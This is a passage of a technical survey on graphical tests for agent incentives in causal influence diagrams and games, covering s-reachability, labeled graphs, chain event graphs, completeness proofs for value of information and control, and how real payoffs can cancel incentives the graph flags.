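S-reachability is the graphical criterion for strategic relevance. To test whether decision D relies on decision D′, we add an imaginary parent to D′ that represents the choice of decision rule at D′. D′ is s-reachable from D if this new parent is d-connected, given D and everything its agent observes, to a parent of one of that agent's utility nodes downstream of D. The connection can remain even when the agent observes D′. In a simple card game, a player who sees an opponent's bet but not the card needs to know the opponent's betting rule to work out what the bet implies about the card.

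Koller and Milch prove that the criterion is sound and complete, but note that it can flag strategic relevance that a particular game lacks.

In a simple example, a switch G determines whether an advertiser can influence users' opinion O. The advertiser chooses A, which is 0 or 1, and wants O to be 1. O equals A when G = 0 and is 0 when G = 1. A recommender chooses D without seeing A, O or G, and neither player can affect G. The recommender earns 1 if G = 1 and D matches O, and otherwise earns nothing.

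The imaginary parent of A is connected to O, which is a parent of the recommender's utility, so A is s-reachable from D. If the game had the same arrows but O always equaled A, the recommender would need to match whatever the advertiser chose, and the graphical test would give the right answer. In the gated game, opinion is always 0 when the recommender can earn anything, so D = 0 is its only optimal choice, whatever the advertiser does. The context-specific test gives the same result, because A → O is vacuous when G = 1 and O has no effect on the recommender's utility when G = 0.

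A small leak affects strategic relevance less than it affects the instrumental control incentive, because strategic relevance requires a change in which choice is best, while the incentive requires only a change in utility. Suppose that opinion follows the advertiser with probability e even when G = 1. If the advertiser chooses 1, D = 0 still matches opinion with probability 1 − e, so D = 0 remains the only best choice as long as e is below 0.5. For a leak between 0 and 0.5, the context-specific test therefore flags the advertiser's decision again, even though the decision is still strategically irrelevant under these payoffs.

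Games can be harder to solve when a graph-based test marks a decision as relevant to another and it is not. Koller and Milch's algorithm solves decisions one at a time where it can, and solves those that rely on each other together, so such an error may make it solve a larger group at once. They tried the algorithm on a game in which landowners along a new road each choose what to build. It solved a version with 34 players in about an hour and 21 minutes, although the full game tree has 3⁶⁸ end points.

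Removing useless observations is also harder with several players. *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios* (Milch and Koller, 2008) describes a robot that wants to eat at the same restaurant as a film star, who wants to avoid the robot. Both can see which restaurant has the prettier sign, but neither cares about this. The standard test cannot remove the observation for either player, because the other might be using it. Yet removing it for both is safe, meaning that any equilibrium of the smaller game is also an equilibrium of the original. This is the opposite of the previous section's example with two copies of a coin, where an agent could lose either copy but not both.

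### Writing the conditions on the arrows

A tree can hide an independence if it branches on the variables in the wrong order. In the gated recommender, the tree for opinion can branch on G first and stop when G = 1, which shows that D → O is vacuous in that context. An equally small tree for the same function branches on D first, stops when D = 0, and branches on G when D = 1. D appears on every branch of this second tree, so the test keeps D → O in every context.

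Pensar, Nyman and colleagues (2013), in *Labeled Directed Acyclic Graphs*, avoid this by labeling each arrow with the values of the child's other parents for which the arrow is vacuous. In the gated recommender, D → O has the label G = 1, and O → U has the label G = 0, whatever D is. G → O has the label D = 0, because opinion is 0 after apolitical posts whatever the switch setting. No single tree for opinion shows the labels on both arrows into O.

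Pensar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an example from Geiger and Heckerman about a guard at a secure building approached by workers, visitors and spies. Spies always wear badges and visitors never do, while female workers wear them more often than male workers. The arrow from gender to badge therefore matters only for workers, and its label is {spy, visitor}. The label reduces the number of probabilities to specify from 11 to 9. Geiger and Heckerman conveyed the same information with two separate graphs.

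Several labels together can imply an unwritten one, and a test that uses only the written labels can then miss an independence. Pensar and colleagues therefore require every implied label to be added. If a label ends up covering all the values of the other parents, the arrow never represents a direct dependence and should be deleted.

Even with complete labels, running the test once can miss an independence. Suppose we remove the direct arrow from posts to clicks in the gated recommender and ask whether D and U are independent given G. If we don't fix the value of G, the test deletes no arrows and finds the path D → O → U open. If we test G = 0 and G = 1 separately, the path is closed in each case, so the independence holds in every distribution that fits the labels. Pensar and colleagues conclude that the test is incomplete without this reasoning by cases, which they credit to Koller and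 Friedman. The diagram is also a counterexample to an earlier theorem by Boutilier and colleagues, which says that for any diagram and set of local independences, some distribution has only the independences that the test finds.

Labels can also show that data are more informative than the arrows suggest. Tikka and colleagues describe a hidden variable L that may influence both X and Y, which normally makes it impossible to work out the effect of X on Y from observation alone. They add an observed variable A that works like the switch. When A = 0, L does not influence X, and when A = 1, X does not influence Y. The effect is then

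$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = P(A=0)\,P(Y \mid X, A=0) + P(A=1)\,P(Y \mid A=1).$$

Here do(X) means setting X from outside. When A = 0, the observed relationship between X and Y is causal. When A = 1, setting X doesn't change Y, so the formula uses the ordinary distribution of Y in that context. Without the labels, an analyst would conclude that no such formula exists.

### Chain event graphs

A chain event graph starts from a tree of everything that can happen rather than a set of variables. *A Graphical method for simplifying Bayesian Games* (Thwaites and Smith, 2017) uses such graphs for games in which different choices lead to very different futures. Points in the tree are in the same stage if the same outcomes can come next with the same probabilities. Points whose complete futures match are in the same position, and the graph merges them.

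Their example is a game between the provider of a radicalising website and a government department. After each has made one decision, a radical group either cuts contact with the provider or cooperates more closely. The provider then posts false information, and the department decides whether to arrest a vulnerable person, who may reveal that the information is false. If the group cut contact, the provider expects payoffs of −10 for itself and 10 for the department whatever happens next. If the group cooperates more closely, it expects 10 for itself and 0 for the department if the person reveals that the information is false, and 30 and 10 otherwise.

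An influence diagram for this game has arrows from both later decisions to the person's response, and from there to the payoffs, but it doesn't show that these decisions stop mattering once the group has cut contact. In the chain event graph, the branch where the group has cut contact can go straight to its payoffs. Thwaites and Smith work backwards from the end, merging decisions with the same future and deleting points where every outcome leads to the same place. The person's response is represented by 128 points in the full tree, 8 in the first chain event graph and 4 after these deletions.

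The same procedure removes the switch and opinion from the gated recommender. Apolitical posts always lead to 0 clicks and political posts to 0.5, so only one decision with two payoffs remains. With a leak, political posts sometimes lead to 1.5 clicks, and the switch and opinion stay in the graph when the recommender chooses them.

However, the reduced graph can miss instrumental control incentives. It contains what a player needs to choose well, but it can leave out a variable through which the choice affects utility. In the original recommender, where O = D at all times, each choice of posts leads to exactly one opinion, so the procedure also deletes opinion there, even though opinion has an instrumental control incentive. An analyst who wants to check incentives has to keep the unreduced graph.

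The reduction also depends on payoffs, which the players may disagree about. Thwaites and Smith note that the department might not expect the same payoffs after the group cuts contact, and could end up with a different graph. The underlying tree can also grow exponentially with the number of variables, but they reply that nobody needs to draw the full graph, since a computer can store it as a list of constraints. But influence diagrams can also be large. Koller and Milch acknowledge that if a game is naturally asymmetric, a simple influence diagram can be exponentially larger than the tree.

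### The cost of an exact answer

Checking ordinary d-separation is fast, even on large diagrams. Tikka and colleagues describe the exact check as coNP-hard when diagrams have labels, which means that a method fast on every labeled diagram would also quickly solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. They also prove, by encoding the logic problem 3-SAT in the labels, that labels make it NP-hard to decide whether a causal effect cannot be worked out from the available data. Fast methods exist for this question when diagrams have no labels.

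These results concern independences and causal effects, but they also matter for incentives. A value of information test that made full use of the labels would need the exact separation check. The quick test based on deleting arrows in one context is sound, so an analyst can trust it when it rules out value of information for a variable. Tikka and colleagues warn that in practice it misses many important independences, and each one it misses can leave a variable wrongly flagged as having value.

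The problem is easier to organise when all the labels depend on switches that have no parents, as in the gated recommender. For causal effects, *Causal Effect Identification with Context-specific Independence Relations of Control Variables* (2021) shows that the question then reduces to a list of ordinary graphs, for which a sound and complete algorithm already exists. The list can still be long, since ten two-valued switches give 1,024 contexts. Tikka and colleagues shorten this kind of work by grouping contexts that leave the same arrows in place and testing only one from each group.

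## The completeness proofs of 2019 to 2024

A proof that a graphical criterion is complete has to show how to turn any diagram the criterion flags into a specified model that has the incentive. Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen attempted such a proof for value of information in 1999, but Everitt and colleagues found a gap in their argument.

### Why dependence is not enough

According to Everitt and colleagues, Nielsen and Jensen argued that an agent needs to observe X if the distribution of utility changes with X when the decision and other observations are held fixed. This condition shows only that utility depends on X. For X to have positive value of information, observing it must raise the highest expected utility the agent can attain.

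Suppose an agent chooses D, which is 0 or 1, and earns D plus the result of a gamble. If X = 0, the gamble pays nothing. If X = 1, it pays 1 or −1 with equal probability. Utility depends on X, since the payoff is certain in one case and uncertain in the other. But expected utility equals D in both cases, so the agent should choose D = 1 whether or not it sees X, and the value of information is 0. Observing the weekend variable in the first section also had no value, but that was because the variable added the same number of clicks whatever the recommender showed. An observation has value only if the best decision depends on what the agent observes.

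Nielsen and Jensen's criterion has a second problem, caused by its wording. It treats X as already known when testing whether X is connected to utility, which closes every path that starts at X. Everitt and colleagues point out that, taken literally, the criterion would miss the high school in the grade predictor, the only observation the predictor needs.

Everitt and colleagues published completeness theorems for value of information and value of control in 2019, and their 2021 paper covers all four incentives. Two other groups independently proved the result for value of information in 2020.

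### Sending a signal along an open path

If an observation W is requisite, the diagram has a directed path from the decision to a utility node and an open path between W and that node. The proof uses functions that send a useful signal along the open path. When the path has no colliders, the coin game from the first section is enough, where W carries the result of the toss.

Colliders make this harder, because a path through a collider is open only if the agent observes the collider or one of its consequences. Take the path W ← S₀ → C ← S₁ → U, and let the agent see W and C before choosing D, which also affects U. Everitt and colleagues would fill in this diagram as follows:

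1. S₀ and S₁ are independent, and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. W copies S₀.
3. C = S₀ × S₁, so C shows only whether the two signs agree.
4. U = D × S₁, so the agent earns 1 if D matches S₁ and loses 1 if D has the opposite sign.
5. Any variable that is not on one of these paths is always 0.

| S₀ | S₁ | W | C | Best decision, W × C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
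| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The agent multiplies its two observations and gets W × C = S₀ × S₀ × S₁ = S₁, so it earns 1 every time. Without W, it sees only C, which is equally likely to be 1 or −1 whatever S₁ is. Its expected utility is 0 under any policy, so W has a value of information of 1. In effect, C is S₁ encrypted with W as the key. On a longer path, each further collider shows whether the next two signs agree, and the agent multiplies all its observations.

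The same model can be used to prove completeness for response incentives. Suppose a directed path leads from another variable X to W. Let X normally be 1, and let W = X × S₀. Setting X to 0 makes W 0 too, so nothing the agent sees carries information about S₁. Its decision can then match S₁ only by luck, which gives an expected utility of 0. An optimal policy achieves a utility of 1 without the intervention, so the intervention must change its decision in at least one circumstance. Every optimal policy therefore responds to X. Everitt and colleagues derive the result for value of information from this one.

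The proof for value of control differs only slightly. X is normally 0, which switches the signal off, and an agent that could set X to 1 would raise its expected utility from 0 to 1. If a directed path leads from X to utility without passing through the decision, the proof needs no signal. Each variable on the path copies the one before it, so the agent gains 1 in utility by changing X from 0 to 1.

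### Copying the decision forward

The construction for instrumental control incentives is simpler. It uses a directed path from the decision D through X to a utility node. D can be 0 or 1, every later variable on the path copies the one before it, and all other variables are 0. Utility then equals D, so the only optimal policy chooses D = 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X instead took the value it would have under D = 0, utility would be 0, so X has an instrumental control incentive.

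In the recommender's diagram, this construction gives O = D and U = O. Clicks depend only on opinion, so the direct arrow from posts to clicks has no effect. The proof does not require real users to behave this way.

The prover chooses the functions, the probabilities and the values that each variable can take. The incentive in the last construction has size 1 because utility is 0 or 1, but the proof would work just as well if utility were 0 or 0.001. Completeness therefore does not show how large a flagged incentive is, or how many of the models on a diagram have it. The prover also handles one variable at a time and switches off the rest of the diagram, so five flags do not establish that any single model has all five incentives.

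In 2019, Everitt and colleagues acknowledged that their criteria can overestimate incentives. They suggested that the "almost all" result for d-connected variables, which they credit to Christopher Meek, could probably be adapted to incentives. They did not prove this, and the weekend recommender is a counterexample for value of information. A completeness proof also cannot establish how often realistic numbers cancel a flagged incentive.

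### Several decisions

These proofs cover agents that make one decision. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extended the result for value of information to agents that make several decisions. In its diagrams, an agent making a decision remembers an earlier observation or decision if an arrow runs from it to the current decision, and otherwise has forgotten it.

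Forgetting can make decisions depend on each other. Suppose an agent sees a fair coin Z and writes a note M, which is 0 or 1. Later it sees only the note and makes a guess D, earning 1 if D = Z. The agent should read 1 as heads if it writes 1 for heads, and as tails if it writes 1 for tails. It cannot work out the best rule for reading without knowing the rule for writing, and vice versa, so the diagram for this problem is insoluble.

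A diagram is soluble if its decisions can be put in an order where the best rule for each one does not depend on the rules used earlier. The test uses the same device as Koller and Milch's test for games, an imaginary parent Π for each decision that represents the choice of its rule. For every decision Dⁱ in the order, the imaginary parents of all earlier decisions must satisfy

$$\Pi^{<i} \perp U(D^i) \mid D^i, \mathrm{Pa}(D^i).$$

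In words, Dⁱ and its observations must d-separate those parents from the utility nodes downstream of Dⁱ. The note diagram fails this test in either order. If the agent could still see the coin when guessing, the diagram would be soluble, because the agent could ignore the note. A diagram is always soluble if the agent never forgets, and some diagrams with forgetful agents are soluble too.

For soluble diagrams, the criterion is to delete arrows from nonrequisite observations one at a time until no such arrows are left. Dennis Nilsson and Steffen Lauritzen proposed this procedure in 2000. They proved that it is sound and that the order of deletion doesn't affect the final diagram. The theorem by van Merwijk and colleagues adds completeness, so an observed variable that is not itself a decision has positive value of information in some model if and only if its arrow survives.

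Repeating the test matters because one deletion can make another possible. Suppose a system sees a user's interests and labels the user's file, then sees both the interests and the label and picks a post. Clicks depend on the interests and the post. The label tells the system nothing useful beyond the interests, so the test first deletes the arrow from the label to the choice of post. Before that deletion, the interests look useful for choosing a label, because the label might affect the post. Afterwards, the label cannot affect clicks, so the test also deletes the arrow from the interests to the choice of label. According to Everitt and colleagues, Bayes-Ball sometimes fails to find useless observations in diagrams with several decisions, and repeated deletion works better.

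### Why a second decision complicates the proof

An agent can use a later decision to make up for information it lacked at an earlier one. Suppose an agent sees a coin before each of two decisions, and earns 1 if the second decision matches the coin. Seeing the coin before the first decision has value 0, because the agent can look at it again before the second. The single-decision construction therefore fails, and the proof needs a model in which the first decision contributes something to the reward that the second cannot.

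For example, suppose two closed boxes each contain a random bit, 0 or 1, and a fair coin picks one of the boxes. The agent chooses which box to open. It then sees the coin, which box it opened and the bit inside, and must name a box and a bit. It earns 1 for naming the box the coin picked, and another 1 if the bit it names is the one in the box it names.

If the agent sees the coin before opening a box, it opens the right one and earns 2. If it doesn't, it opens the wrong box half of the time. In that case it can still name the right box, but it has to guess the bit inside, so it earns 1.5 on average. Its expected utility without seeing the coin first is (2 + 1.5) / 2 = 1.75, so seeing the coin before the first decision is worth 0.25.

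The proof by van Merwijk and colleagues contains a model of this kind, with one reward for choosing the right index and another for reporting the bit at that index. When there are more decisions, they link such constructions in a tree, then solve the decisions from last to first. Because the paths may share variables, they split each shared variable into separate copies, prove the result in the larger diagram and pack the copies back into one variable. A variable such as user opinion may therefore have to hold several unrelated bits, which makes the model even less like a real system.

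Van Merwijk and colleagues apply the criterion to a system that receives suggested actions from a person at each step. The criterion flags every suggestion, which they say formalises an earlier claim that such a system can learn about its reward from human orders. This shows only that such learning is possible, because the arrows would be the same if the person chose suggestions at random, and the suggestions would then be worthless.

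### Remembering a decision that was never in doubt

The 2022 theorem excludes memories of the agent's own decisions. Van Merwijk and colleagues explain why with a diagram in which the agent makes a decision D₁, sees it, and then makes a second decision D₂, and both decisions affect utility. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) uses the same diagram to show how a deterministic policy creates an independence that d-separation does not detect.

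Suppose the agent earns 1 if D₁ and D₂ match and 0 otherwise. D₁ has its own arrow to utility, so d-separation marks it as requisite for D₂. But the agent can choose 0 both times and earn 1 without remembering D₁, so the value of information is 1 − 1 = 0.

Other payoffs would give the same result, because the agent sees nothing before choosing D₁ and can settle on the best pair of decisions in advance. Memory would be useful if the agent chose D₁ at random. With a coin toss, for example, remembering D₁ would raise expected utility from 0.5 to 1. But Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim proved in 2020 that no random policy does better than the best deterministic one.

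Carey and colleagues find such cases with a rule that they credit to Lee and Bareinboim and to earlier work by Geiger and Pearl. It works like the recursive rule for deterministic separation, but it adds a decision to the known set when all of that decision's observations are already in the set.

In the matching problem, D₁ has no observations, so the rule adds it immediately. D₁ then counts as known even if the agent cannot see it, so the test classifies the memory as useless. In the note problem, the agent writes M after seeing the coin. The coin is not in the set, so the rule does not add M, and the test still classifies the note as useful. This is correct, since seeing the note raises expected utility from 0.5 to 1.

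The rule holds only when the agent's actions go as planned. If the first action comes out wrong 10% of the time, an agent without memory that always aims for 0 matches only 90% of the time. Seeing the result of the first action is then worth 0.1, because that result now has its own noise and the policy no longer determines it.

### Cases without a completeness proof

Lee and Bareinboim also published a sound criterion in 2020 that covers insoluble diagrams. It can clear some memories of past decisions that simpler tests flag. Its first condition concerns whether the choice of a decision rule can still affect the outcome given other decisions, their observations and everything these determine. Carey and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary in one sense. If every observation in a diagram is requisite and fails the condition, and every decision can affect the outcome, then each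 observation has positive value of information in some model. This result covers the diagram of the note problem.

Their proof has to control how much an agent can write down. In a variant of the two-box example, the coin decides which box opens. The agent sees the coin and the bit in the open box, then writes a note. Later it must name a box and the bit inside, and it earns 1 if the bit is correct, whichever box it names. The question is whether seeing the coin again at this later point helps the agent.

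| The note can hold | Expected utility with the coin | Expected utility without the coin | Value of seeing the coin again |
|---|---|---|---|
| one bit | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| two bits | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With a two-bit note, the agent can record both the box and its contents, so it doesn't need the coin. With a one-bit note, it can record the contents and use the coin to remember which box they came from. Without the coin, a one-bit note allows only two answers, but there are four equally likely cases, because the agent may have seen either bit in either box. It can be certain of answering correctly in two of these cases and have an even chance in the other two, for an average of 0.75. The graph has the same arrows for either note length. Carey and colleagues therefore limit the note to one bit to prove that the coin can have value.

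Another diagram has noise in a variable that would otherwise reveal the observation being tested. The agent's best expected utility is 10.99 with the observation and 10.95 without it, a difference of 0.04. In a completeness proof, this difference counts as much as the 0.5 in the coin game.

Adding two more decisions to that diagram makes the construction fail. The agent can spread the missing information across both new decisions, then recover it later by checking whether they differ. It earns the maximum of 11 with or without the observation. The observation is therefore worthless under those functions, but it might have value under others. Carey and colleagues leave open whether a new construction can work or whether Lee and Bareinboim's criterion is incomplete.

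Questions about the other incentives also remain open when a graph contains several decisions. The 2022 paper lists value of control, response incentives and instrumental control incentives as future work. An analyst can avoid the problem by treating the choice of a whole strategy as one decision, or by assuming fixed policies for later decisions. The second option changes the question, because the result then depends on how the analyst expects the agent to behave later.

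### Conclusions without numbers

Everitt and colleagues describe their reliance on arrows as both a strength and a weakness, because an analyst can draw formal conclusions without numbers but cannot compare how strong the incentives are. If the diagram is uncertain, they suggest repeating the analysis on several plausible versions, which is practical because the tests are simple.

The 2019 paper also calls the assumption of perfect rationality almost always unrealistic, but defends it as a guide to what an agent strives towards as it becomes more capable. It notes that incentives often depend as much on what an agent believes as on how the world works. An agent with a false belief about what affects its reward may act on an incentive that the true diagram rules out. The diagrams also assume that an agent reasons about the causal effects of its decisions, and the paper says that other kinds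 of agent might need a different theory.

Graph-based tests can also give the wrong answer when causal relationships change with circumstances. Everitt and colleagues discuss Stuart Armstrong's proposal for a question-answering system that cannot earn reward from self-fulfilling prophecies, such as causing a bankruptcy by predicting it. A random draw puts the system in one of two modes. In the first, people read the answer, but the system's reward is always 0. In the second, nobody reads the answer, and the system is rewarded for accuracy once the true answer is known. Everitt and colleagues draw a separate diagram for each mode, and neither has a directed path from the answer through the state of the world to the reward. A single diagram for both modes would need the arrows from both diagrams, which together form such a path, so the criterion would flag an instrumental control incentive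 on the state of the world.

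## Flagged incentives that the real numbers cancel

A system's actual functions and payoffs can cancel an incentive that the graph flags, even when every arrow represents a real dependence. The information may be too weak to change the decision, opposite outcomes may have the same payoff, or two effects of the decision may offset each other. Only some of these cancellations survive small changes in the numbers.

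### Information too weak to change the decision

In the earlier sensor example, the agent guesses W after seeing two coins, which give the right answer with probability 1 − q, and a sensor X, which is right with probability 0.9. When the coins and the sensor disagree, the agent should follow whichever is more reliable. Its best expected utility is therefore the larger of 1 − q and 0.9. For q up to 0.5, the sensor's value of information is

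$$\max(1-q,\ 0.9)-(1-q)=\max(0,\ q-0.1).$$

| Probability q that W flips | Chance that the coins are right when the sensor disagrees | Value of information of the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 84% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 68% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 31% | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.4 |

When q = 0.05, the agent starts 95% sure of the coins' answer, and a contrary reading from the sensor lowers this to 68%. The sensor is informative, but the coins' answer is still the better guess, so the agent acts as it would have without the sensor. The only optimal policy ignores X, so neither X nor W has a response incentive, although the graphical criteria flag both.

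This false alarm does not depend on the exact numbers. If W flipped 6% of the time instead of 5%, and the sensor were right 91% of the time, the sensor would still be worthless. In general, if W flips at rate q and the sensor errs at rate e, the sensor is worth max(0, q − e), as long as neither rate exceeds 0.5.

The sensor still has value of control, even though a reading from it has no value to the agent. When q = 0.05, an agent that could replace the sensor with an exact copy of W would earn 1 instead of 0.95.

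### Payoffs that treat opposites alike

Suppose a system makes a prediction D of a number T, and its loss is the squared error (T − D)². A variable S, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, changes only the spread of T. T is equally likely to be 1 or −1 if S = 0, and equally likely to be 3 or −3 if S = 1. The criterion flags S for value of information because S affects T, and T affects the loss.

The best prediction under squared error is the average of T, which is 0 whatever S is. The expected squared error is 1 when S = 0 and 9 when S = 1, so it averages 5 whether or not the system sees S. The system can use S to estimate how large its error will be, but not which way to adjust the prediction.

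If the penalty is now 3 per unit for predicting too low and 1 per unit for predicting too high, the system should aim high, by an amount that depends on the spread.

| What the system knows | Best prediction | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| S = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| S = 1 | 3 | 3 |
| nothing about S | anything from 1 to 3 | 3 |

The cost averages 2 with S and 3 without it, so the value of information is 1. The arrows and the distribution of T are the same as before.

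Symmetry of this kind is easy to break. If the penalties are k for each unit the prediction is too low and 1 for each unit it is too high, the value of S is (k − 1)/2 for k between 1 and 3. That is zero when the penalties are equal and 0.05 when k = 1.1. Under squared error, S also gains value if the average of T shifts to m when S = 1 but stays at 0 when S = 0. Its value is then m²/4, which is 0.0025 for m = 0.1. But if the system can predict only whole numbers, 0 remains the best prediction in both cases, and the value of S is zero again.

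Symmetry can also remove an instrumental control incentive. Suppose a recommender can show only posts from one political extreme or the other, D = −1 or D = 1. The user adopts the position of the posts, so O = D, and clicks more when that opinion is stronger, so U = O². Either decision gets 1 click. Switching the opinion to the value it would have under the other decision would not change the number of clicks, so opinion has no instrumental control incentive, even though every policy leaves the user at an extreme.

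If we add neutral posts, D = 0, they produce O = 0 and no clicks. The optimal policies and their effect on users stay the same. But the recommender could now set opinion to 0, which would reduce clicks from 1 to 0. Opinion therefore has an instrumental control incentive. Adding an option that the recommender never uses created this incentive, so the result of the analysis depends on which decisions the analyst lists.

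### Effects that offset each other

Let D be 1 if the recommender shows political posts and 0 if it doesn't. Let opinion be O = D and clicks be U = O − D. Political posts gain one click by changing opinion and lose one directly, so U is 0 whatever the recommender shows, and every policy is optimal.

Everitt and colleagues note that an instrumental control incentive on a variable corresponds to what Judea Pearl calls a natural indirect effect, the effect the decision has through that variable alone. Here, switching from apolitical to political posts has an indirect effect of 1 through opinion, even though a direct effect of −1 brings the total to 0. If the posts are political but opinion takes the value it would have under apolitical ones, clicks fall from 0 to −1. If the posts are apolitical but opinion takes the value it would have under political ones, clicks rise from 0 to 1. A recommender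 that chooses at random also gets a different average number of clicks under at least one of these changes.

Opinion therefore still has an incentive, provided that the alternative decision can depend on the policy. If the definition fixed one alternative for all policies, a policy that always chose it would produce no difference, and the incentive would disappear.

If the direct penalty for political posts is larger, so that U = O − 2D, apolitical posts are the only optimal choice. The recommender then leaves opinion at 0, but opinion still has an instrumental control incentive, because changing O to 1 while keeping the posts apolitical would produce 1 click.

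The result is different when the effects pass through a variable before they separate. Let X = D, A = X, B = X and U = A − B. The criterion flags X, A and B. The table shows what happens when the agent chooses D = 1 and we set one variable to the value it would have had under D = 0.

| Variable changed | A | B | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

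Changing X changes A and B by the same amount, so there is no incentive on X, but there are still incentives on A and B. For example, X could be a user's opinion, A the extra clicks it brings, and B an amount the designers subtract from the reward to offset those clicks. If they subtract exactly the extra clicks, the recommender gains nothing by changing opinions. If they subtract only 90% of them, so that U = A − 0.9B, opinion has an instrumental control incentive of size 0.1, and the only optimal policy is D = 1.

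### The argument that cancellation is rare

Researchers who infer causal graphs from data also have to deal with cancellation. Many of their algorithms assume that a distribution is faithful to its graph, meaning it has no independences beyond those that d-separation finds. Meek (1995), in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, proved that, for discrete variables, the unfaithful distributions on any graph have measure zero, so the chance of getting one by drawing the probabilities at random from any smooth distribution is zero. Jiji Zhang and Peter Spirtes, in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, describe this kind of result as perhaps the most powerful defence of the faithfulness assumption, and the most common.

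The proof has three steps:

1. An independence that d-separation does not guarantee can hold only if the probabilities satisfy a polynomial equation, and some probabilities do not satisfy it.
2. The solutions to such an equation have no volume, just as a curve has no area.
3. A graph has only finitely many possible independences, and finitely many sets without volume still have no volume when combined.

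The sensor, like the weekend recommender, shows that this does not carry over to value of information. Given the coins, the covariance of X and W is q(1 − q)(1 − 2e). If q and e both range from 0 to 0.5, the covariance is zero only on two edges of the square, where q = 0 or e = 0.5. But the sensor has zero value whenever e is at least q, which is half of the square. If we draw q and e uniformly from the square, X and W are dependent with probability 1, yet the sensor is worthless with probability 0.5.

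Zero value of information requires only that, given the agent's other observations, one decision is at least as good as the rest whatever X turns out to be. This condition is a set of inequalities, so it can hold over a whole region of parameter values. The same applies to response incentives.

A newer form of the rarity argument has the same problem. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (Boeken, Forré and Mooij, 2024) extends the result to networks with almost any kind of variable. There is no standard measure of volume for these networks, so the paper uses the distance between two distributions, defined as the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event. It proves that the faithful distributions are open and dense, which means that a faithful distribution stays faithful under small enough changes, and every unfaithful one has faithful ones arbitrarily close to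 it. But models with positive value of information are not dense, because every combination of the two rates near q = 0.05 and e = 0.1 gives the sensor zero value.

Boeken and colleagues also warn that a set can be small in one sense and large in another. Their example is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that contains no interval, however short, but has a total length of one half. The choice of distance also matters, because with a weaker distance, the distributions that have a given conditional independence can themselves be dense.

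Meek's reasoning does work for instrumental control incentives. Suppose we fix the values each variable can take and let all the model's probabilities vary, including those with which the noise selects each function. For a given deterministic policy, observation and alternative decision, the two sides of the definition are equal only where a polynomial in these probabilities is zero. The completeness proof's construction, which copies the decision forward, shows that this polynomial is not zero everywhere, so its zeros have no volume. There are finitely many combinations to check, and ties between decisions also have no volume. A model drawn at random on a flagged diagram therefore has the incentive with probability 1. The recommender with two extremes and the model with U = A − B are exceptions. This argument shows only that the incentive is not exactly zero.

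### Almost zero

Meek suggested that near-violations of faithfulness are the interesting cases for learning from data. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues studied how common these are in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2013). In their models, each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus normally distributed noise, and each weight is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1.

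In the smallest example with opposing paths, X₁ affects X₃ both directly and through X₂. The covariance of X₁ and X₃ is a₁₃ + a₁₂a₂₃, where each a is the weight on one arrow. The weights that make this exactly zero form a curved surface inside the cube of possible weights. The weights that bring the correlation within a small distance λ of zero form a layer with positive volume around that surface.

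Uhler and colleagues count a model as nearly unfaithful if any correlation that the graph allows, with or without other variables held fixed, is no larger than λ. They prove lower bounds on the share of such models for several graph shapes. The last column applies their formulas to p = 10 variables and λ = 0.01.

| Shape of the graph | Lower bound | 10 variables, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| tree | 1 − (1 − λ)^(p − 1) | 9% |
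| single loop, ignoring the direction of the arrows | 1 − (1 − λ)^(p + (p − 1)(p − 2)/2) | 37% |
| one variable affecting another through all the rest | 1 − (1 − λ)^((p − 2)(2^(p − 3) + 1)) | over 99.9% |

A model is counted if even one of its correlations is weak, and the number of correlations grows quickly with the size of the graph. The percentages are therefore much higher than the chance that any particular incentive is close to zero. They also depend on the range of the weights. If the weights could be ten times larger, the formulas would use λ/10 instead of λ.

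An incentive can also be weak when there are no opposing paths. Suppose the decision affects utility through a single chain of arrows, and each arrow's weight is drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. Switching the decision from 0 to 1 changes utility by the product of the weights. The criterion flags every such chain, but the chance that this product is smaller than 0.01 in size is about 6% for two arrows, 16% for three and 32% for four.

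### Systems built to cancel

Arguments that cancellation is rare don't apply to regulated systems, because those arguments assume that nothing adjusts the numbers to fit each other. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, argues that control systems violate faithfulness because their purpose is to hold a variable constant against disturbances. Variables with a strong causal connection can then have a correlation indistinguishable from zero, and this remains true when the system's parameters change.

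Boeken and colleagues mention a thermostat that turns up the heating when someone opens a window, to keep the room at the same temperature. Suppose the open window would cool the room by 4 degrees, and each unit of heating warms it by 2 degrees. The thermostat adds 2 units, so the total effect of opening the window is −4 + 2 × 2 = 0. If each unit warmed the room by only 1 degree, the thermostat would add 4 units, and the total would still be zero. The effects cancel because the thermostat sets the number of units to match the other two numbers. If all three were drawn independently, they would almost never cancel.

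People who design rewards can also make incentives cancel. Squared error penalises high and low predictions equally because someone chose that formula. Designers include the correction B in U = A − B to remove the incentive on opinion. If they re-estimate B whenever users change, the cancellation can last even though the numbers change. Such systems may be common in practice even if they have measure zero among all possible models.

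Regulation works only within limits. If the heater reaches full power at 3 units and the room needs 4, opening the window cools the room by 1 degree. Similarly, a correction that designers fitted to ordinary posts may be wrong for a new kind of post. A recommender searching for high rewards would then favour posts that bring more clicks than the correction removes.

### Which cancellations to trust

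People who use the graphical criterion as a first screen can argue that it should ignore fragile cancellations, because it is meant for cases where nobody knows the exact numbers those cancellations depend on. Flagging an incentive that turns out to be zero leads to an unnecessary check, but if the screen clears an incentive that returns when users or payoffs change slightly, the designers may not notice it until the system is in use.

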